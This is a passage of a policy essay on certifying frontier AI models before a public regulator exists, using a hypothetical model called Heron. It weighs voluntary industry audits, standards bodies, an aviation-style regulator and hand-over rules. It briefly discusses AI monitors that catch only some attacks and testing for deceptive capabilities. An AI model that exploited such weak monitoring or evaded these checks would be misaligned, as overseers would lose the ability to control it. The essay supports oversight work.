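| An internal team that checks the controls | Computers that nobody connected to the monitoring | Problems its own managers would rather not hear about |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Staff who close alerts without reading them | Anything outside the access and scope in the contract |
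| An independent committee of the board | Managers who know about a fault and leave it | Faults that none of the reports mention |

The layers support one another reasonably well. An engineer who finds a broken monitor has a team to report it to, and an auditor ignored by the managers can go to the directors.

However, the auditor's job under the Accord is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If Heron's developer intends its monitor to catch one attack in five, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitor works. The Accord contains no standard for judging that one in five is too few.

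Mondaq lists other omissions. The Accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence, or require anyone to publish the audit results. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the Accord doesn't require the company to fix them before launch.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the commitment's text supports the criticism, because a developer could meet it by hiring either METR for six months or a consultant for a week.

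American law on company accounts is a model for fuller disclosure. Large listed companies must publish an outside auditor's opinion on their financial controls, and the opinion must include any serious weakness the auditor finds. Investors then learn about the weakness at the same time as everyone else, whereas under the Accord, Heron's customers would depend on the developer to tell them.

### The first deadlines

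Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October he announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

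On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies and set dates. The table combines two accounts of the White House statement, from CNA (2026) and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

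The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now notice a missed deadline. But the auditor may start work a month before the minimum standards are ready. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks to a few months, so in January most of the board committees will probably have plans to review but few findings. The standards are also internal, which suggests that each company could set its own minimum.

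The companies seem to recognise the problem. TNOnline reports that they stressed that audits of internal controls need standards, and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Coordinating would at least let the six compare methods, but the forum is an industry body, so developers would still write the rules for their own audits.

OpenAI has already named assessors. ITPro reported that OpenAI said in November that its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire supported its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds this claim plausible, even though he thinks the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. This shows how little the Accord requires. The four assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so OpenAI may need another assessor to check its controls on biological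 and chemical threats. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, whose work covers those threats.

The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the period began with the announcement on 4 October, it ends on 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline. The report would be a good place to name any company that missed a deadline.

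The Accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. If Heron's developer advertised that it complied with the Accord but had never hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive. A developer can avoid this risk by saying nothing about compliance.

### When a company changes its promise

Companies can also change their voluntary promises after making them. Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

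Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also pointed out that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Suppose Heron has a flaw that takes three months to fix, and launching with the flaw would cost its developer $100 million in accidents. If the developer pauses alone, it loses $300 million of business to a rival, so it launches. If the rival has the same flaw and both pause, each loses only $50 million from the delay. Both would be better off pausing together, but each would lose more by pausing alone than by launching.

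But if every developer paused only when it had a significant lead, none would pause in a close race, when they are probably most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports a rule that binds all developers. It also gives reason to doubt any safety promise that would be expensive for one company to keep alone.

Political changes can weaken promises too. In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to commit to security testing and information sharing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would continue (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). Only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't prove that they abandoned their testing. FedScoop also cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on adversarial testing and cybersecurity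 but more work to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. We would expect this pattern if companies mainly kept the promises that also served their own interests.

Governments have continued to collect voluntary commitments. On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a call from Paris for independent assessments and ways to interrupt models. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions. The statement did mention a public directory of non-sensitive results, which would help certifiers if companies contributed bad results as well as good ones. On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". *King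 Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

A certifier can't stop Heron's developer from weakening its policy, so the certificate should name the exact version that the certifier used and lapse if the developer adopts a weaker one. The contract should also require 60 days' notice of any change. Anthropic at least revised its policy openly, so customers could compare the versions. A company that quietly stopped following a policy it had left unchanged would be harder to catch.

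### An industry body or an aviation-style regulator

Promises would be harder to withdraw if a permanent body oversaw them. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, proposed one on 14 July 2026 in an essay that called for a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

Hassabis based his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

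Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a public regulator like the one for aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and can ground it later. Anthropic's June proposal would similarly have let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests, though the company's later draft bill would leave that decision to a judge.

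The table fills in some details of the regulator from aviation, since a proposal for AI could differ.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Aviation-style regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The companies it tests | Taxes and public budgets |
| Speed | Months, if the companies agree | Years, because it needs a law, a budget and staff |
| Expertise | Can match industry salaries | Has classified knowledge, but pays less |
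| Main route to capture | Members fund it and may help run it | Officials come to depend on the makers' experts |
| Power to refuse a release | None at first; later, if a law makes a pass compulsory | Yes, from the start |

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave the body's planned name and noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to proceed without it and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Anthropic is helping to build this industry body while its chief executive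 argues for a regulator, and the two positions are compatible if the body is temporary.

Without federal oversight, the body would lack what gives FINRA its authority. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. A broker expelled from FINRA can lose its livelihood, but a developer could leave the new body and release Heron the next day.

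Industry bodies and regulators are more evenly matched on expertise. Nguyen and colleagues observe that people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector, and an industry body could hire them sooner than a government could. But OpenAI concedes in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence or its secure computing environments. An industry body would need government help to test Heron's knowledge of nerve agents, and a regulator would need people who had worked at the companies.

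Under either design, the industry can capture, or gain control of, the body that is supposed to check it. In 1980, American steel companies that made pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep a rival product, plastic conduit, out of the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow the plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to shield one of the companies, Allied Tube, from antitrust liability, but by then the plastic's makers had lost years of sales.

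The FAA lacked the staff to check everything itself and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, after China and Europe had already acted. So a regulator with the power to refuse approval can still approve something dangerous if it relies too much on the maker's engineers. But it can also stop further harm, whereas an industry body that had wrongly passed Heron could only ask the developer to withdraw it.

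For the next year or two, the choice is probably between Hassabis's design and nothing, because Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create a regulator. His plan to make submission compulsory once the process has "proved itself" is sensible, but somebody has to decide when that has happened. If the companies decide, they can prolong the voluntary stage for as long as it suits them.

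### What a hand-over needs

American electrical safety offers a useful precedent. OSHA's 1988 rules for recognising private laboratories gave two established ones, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, recognition for five years, after which both had to apply for renewal. This let OSHA use their experience immediately without committing to recognise them permanently.

An interim regime for AI should have an end date from the start. For example, the certifying body's charter could provide that it stops issuing certificates a year after a regulator opens or on 31 December 2029, whichever comes first. The fixed date would stop companies from extending the arrangement indefinitely, but it might leave no one checking models if Congress has not created a regulator by then. To avoid that, the body could keep testing models and publishing the results after the end date, but lose the right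 to call a model certified. Developers that wanted the label back would have a reason to lobby for a regulator.

The regulator will also need records, because a certificate that reads "Heron 1.0 passed" would show almost nothing about how the certifier reached that result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that assessments disclose the system tested, its access to tools, and the harness (the software that runs the test). The certifier should add every failed run, the full transcripts, earlier drafts of the report, and any requests for access that the developer refused.

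Confidentiality agreements could keep all of this from a future regulator, so the developer has to consent in advance. A clause in Heron's certification contract could let the certifier hand its files to any public body that later takes over the work, with the same protection for trade secrets. Developers will accept this more readily now than after a certifier has recorded findings that embarrass them.

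Someone also has to decide whether certificates issued before the hand-over still count. A new regulator might start with 40 interim certificates in force, each valid for another three months, and be able to review four models a month. If it cancelled every certificate on the first day, customers would lose a source of information and get little in return. If it let them run out, it would have reviewed only 12 models after three months, and the other 28 would have no certificate, however safe they were. It would be better to extend the certificates for up to a year and review the most dangerous models first. The regulator would finish all 40 reviews in ten months.

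One extension can lead to another, though. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices let many products stay on sale with certificates from the old system until May 2024. In 2023, the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the product's risk, because there were too few notified bodies to issue new certificates in time. An AI regulator could resist the same pressure by refusing to extend certificates that have incomplete records or cover models with the most dangerous capabilities.

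Funding needs to be settled before the companies have grown used to paying for everything. Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts, each with its own arrangements:

- Safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would be paid for only with money from outside the AI industry.
- Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, so that results from different evaluators are comparable.
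- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. RAND, for example, could contribute its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

This would remove the most worrying conflict, in which a developer pays the people who decide how dangerous its model may be, but other routes to influence would remain. A company that pays for the tools can neglect the ones that produce awkward results, and foundations that fund specifications may have friends or investments in the industry.

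Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to commit funding for several years in the same agreement that grants access to its models, including those it uses only internally. Heron's developer then couldn't quietly withdraw one while taking credit for the other. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because officials in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust an industry-funded American body. Those seats would also make a hand-over easier, since some of the people involved would already answer to a government.

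### Certify now, or wait?

Supporters of interim certification expect it to help establish public oversight later. Evaluators learn by doing audits, and legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do. The Accord notes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California has already written safety frameworks into law, though each developer still sets its own thresholds.

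Critics fear that interim certification will postpone regulation, because a legislator who hears that outside experts already certify AI models may move on to another problem. Crowell & Moring contrast the June order, which set up government scrutiny of models before release, with the Accord's lighter "self-policing" in September. The companies' decision to build a standards body without federal oversight could also support the critics. But OpenAI is asking for public rules while it builds private ones. Its *ai policy window* presents the voluntary effort as something to build "with or without government support" and endorses California's two bills on AI auditors.

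How much delay would make interim certificates a bad bargain? Suppose uncertified models cause 100 units of harm a year, interim certificates cut this to 60, and a regulator would cut it to 20. Without interim certificates, the regulator arrives in three years. With them, it arrives *d* years later than that. Over the whole period of 3 + *d* years, the harm is

without interim certificates: 3 × 100 + 20*d* = 300 + 20*d*

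with interim certificates: 60 × (3 + *d*) = 180 + 60*d*

The totals are equal when *d* = 3, so these certificates are worth having unless they delay the regulator by more than three years. If they cut the harm only to 90, the break-even delay falls to about five months. Weak certificates therefore justify hardly any delay, but they may reassure legislators as much as good ones do.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the historical evidence is inconclusive. OSHA's rules came 94 years after Underwriters Laboratories opened, but in the meantime the public had some legal protection in cities that had adopted the private safety codes.

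Some people want to hold back new frontier models until a competent body can examine them and refuse permission for their release. The campaign group PauseAI goes further and wants to stop the largest training runs. The case for waiting is that a developer should have to show that its model is safe before exposing the public to it, and that no one can yet check. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which supports this case. An interim certificate might also give a risky release undeserved respectability.

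The practical objection to waiting is that somebody has to enforce it. Legislators who can forbid all releases until a regulator is ready can also create the regulator. If the wait is voluntary, companies are likely to abandon it, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. Waiting would also leave the regulator's staff to judge Heron without having seen how earlier models failed in use. Meanwhile, the companies would continue to use more capable models internally, where outsiders see least.

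The argument for waiting is much stronger for models whose release nobody can reverse. A legislature could pass a short law that prohibits open-weight release above a set level of hacking or biological capability until a named public body has reviewed the model. The American or British government testing centre could do the first reviews, since there would be few of them. Developers would lose some sales and researchers would lose access to some useful models, but they could recover both if the model passed. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the certifier can first certify it for a small group of users and a short period, and tell the public if it refuses to renew the certificate.
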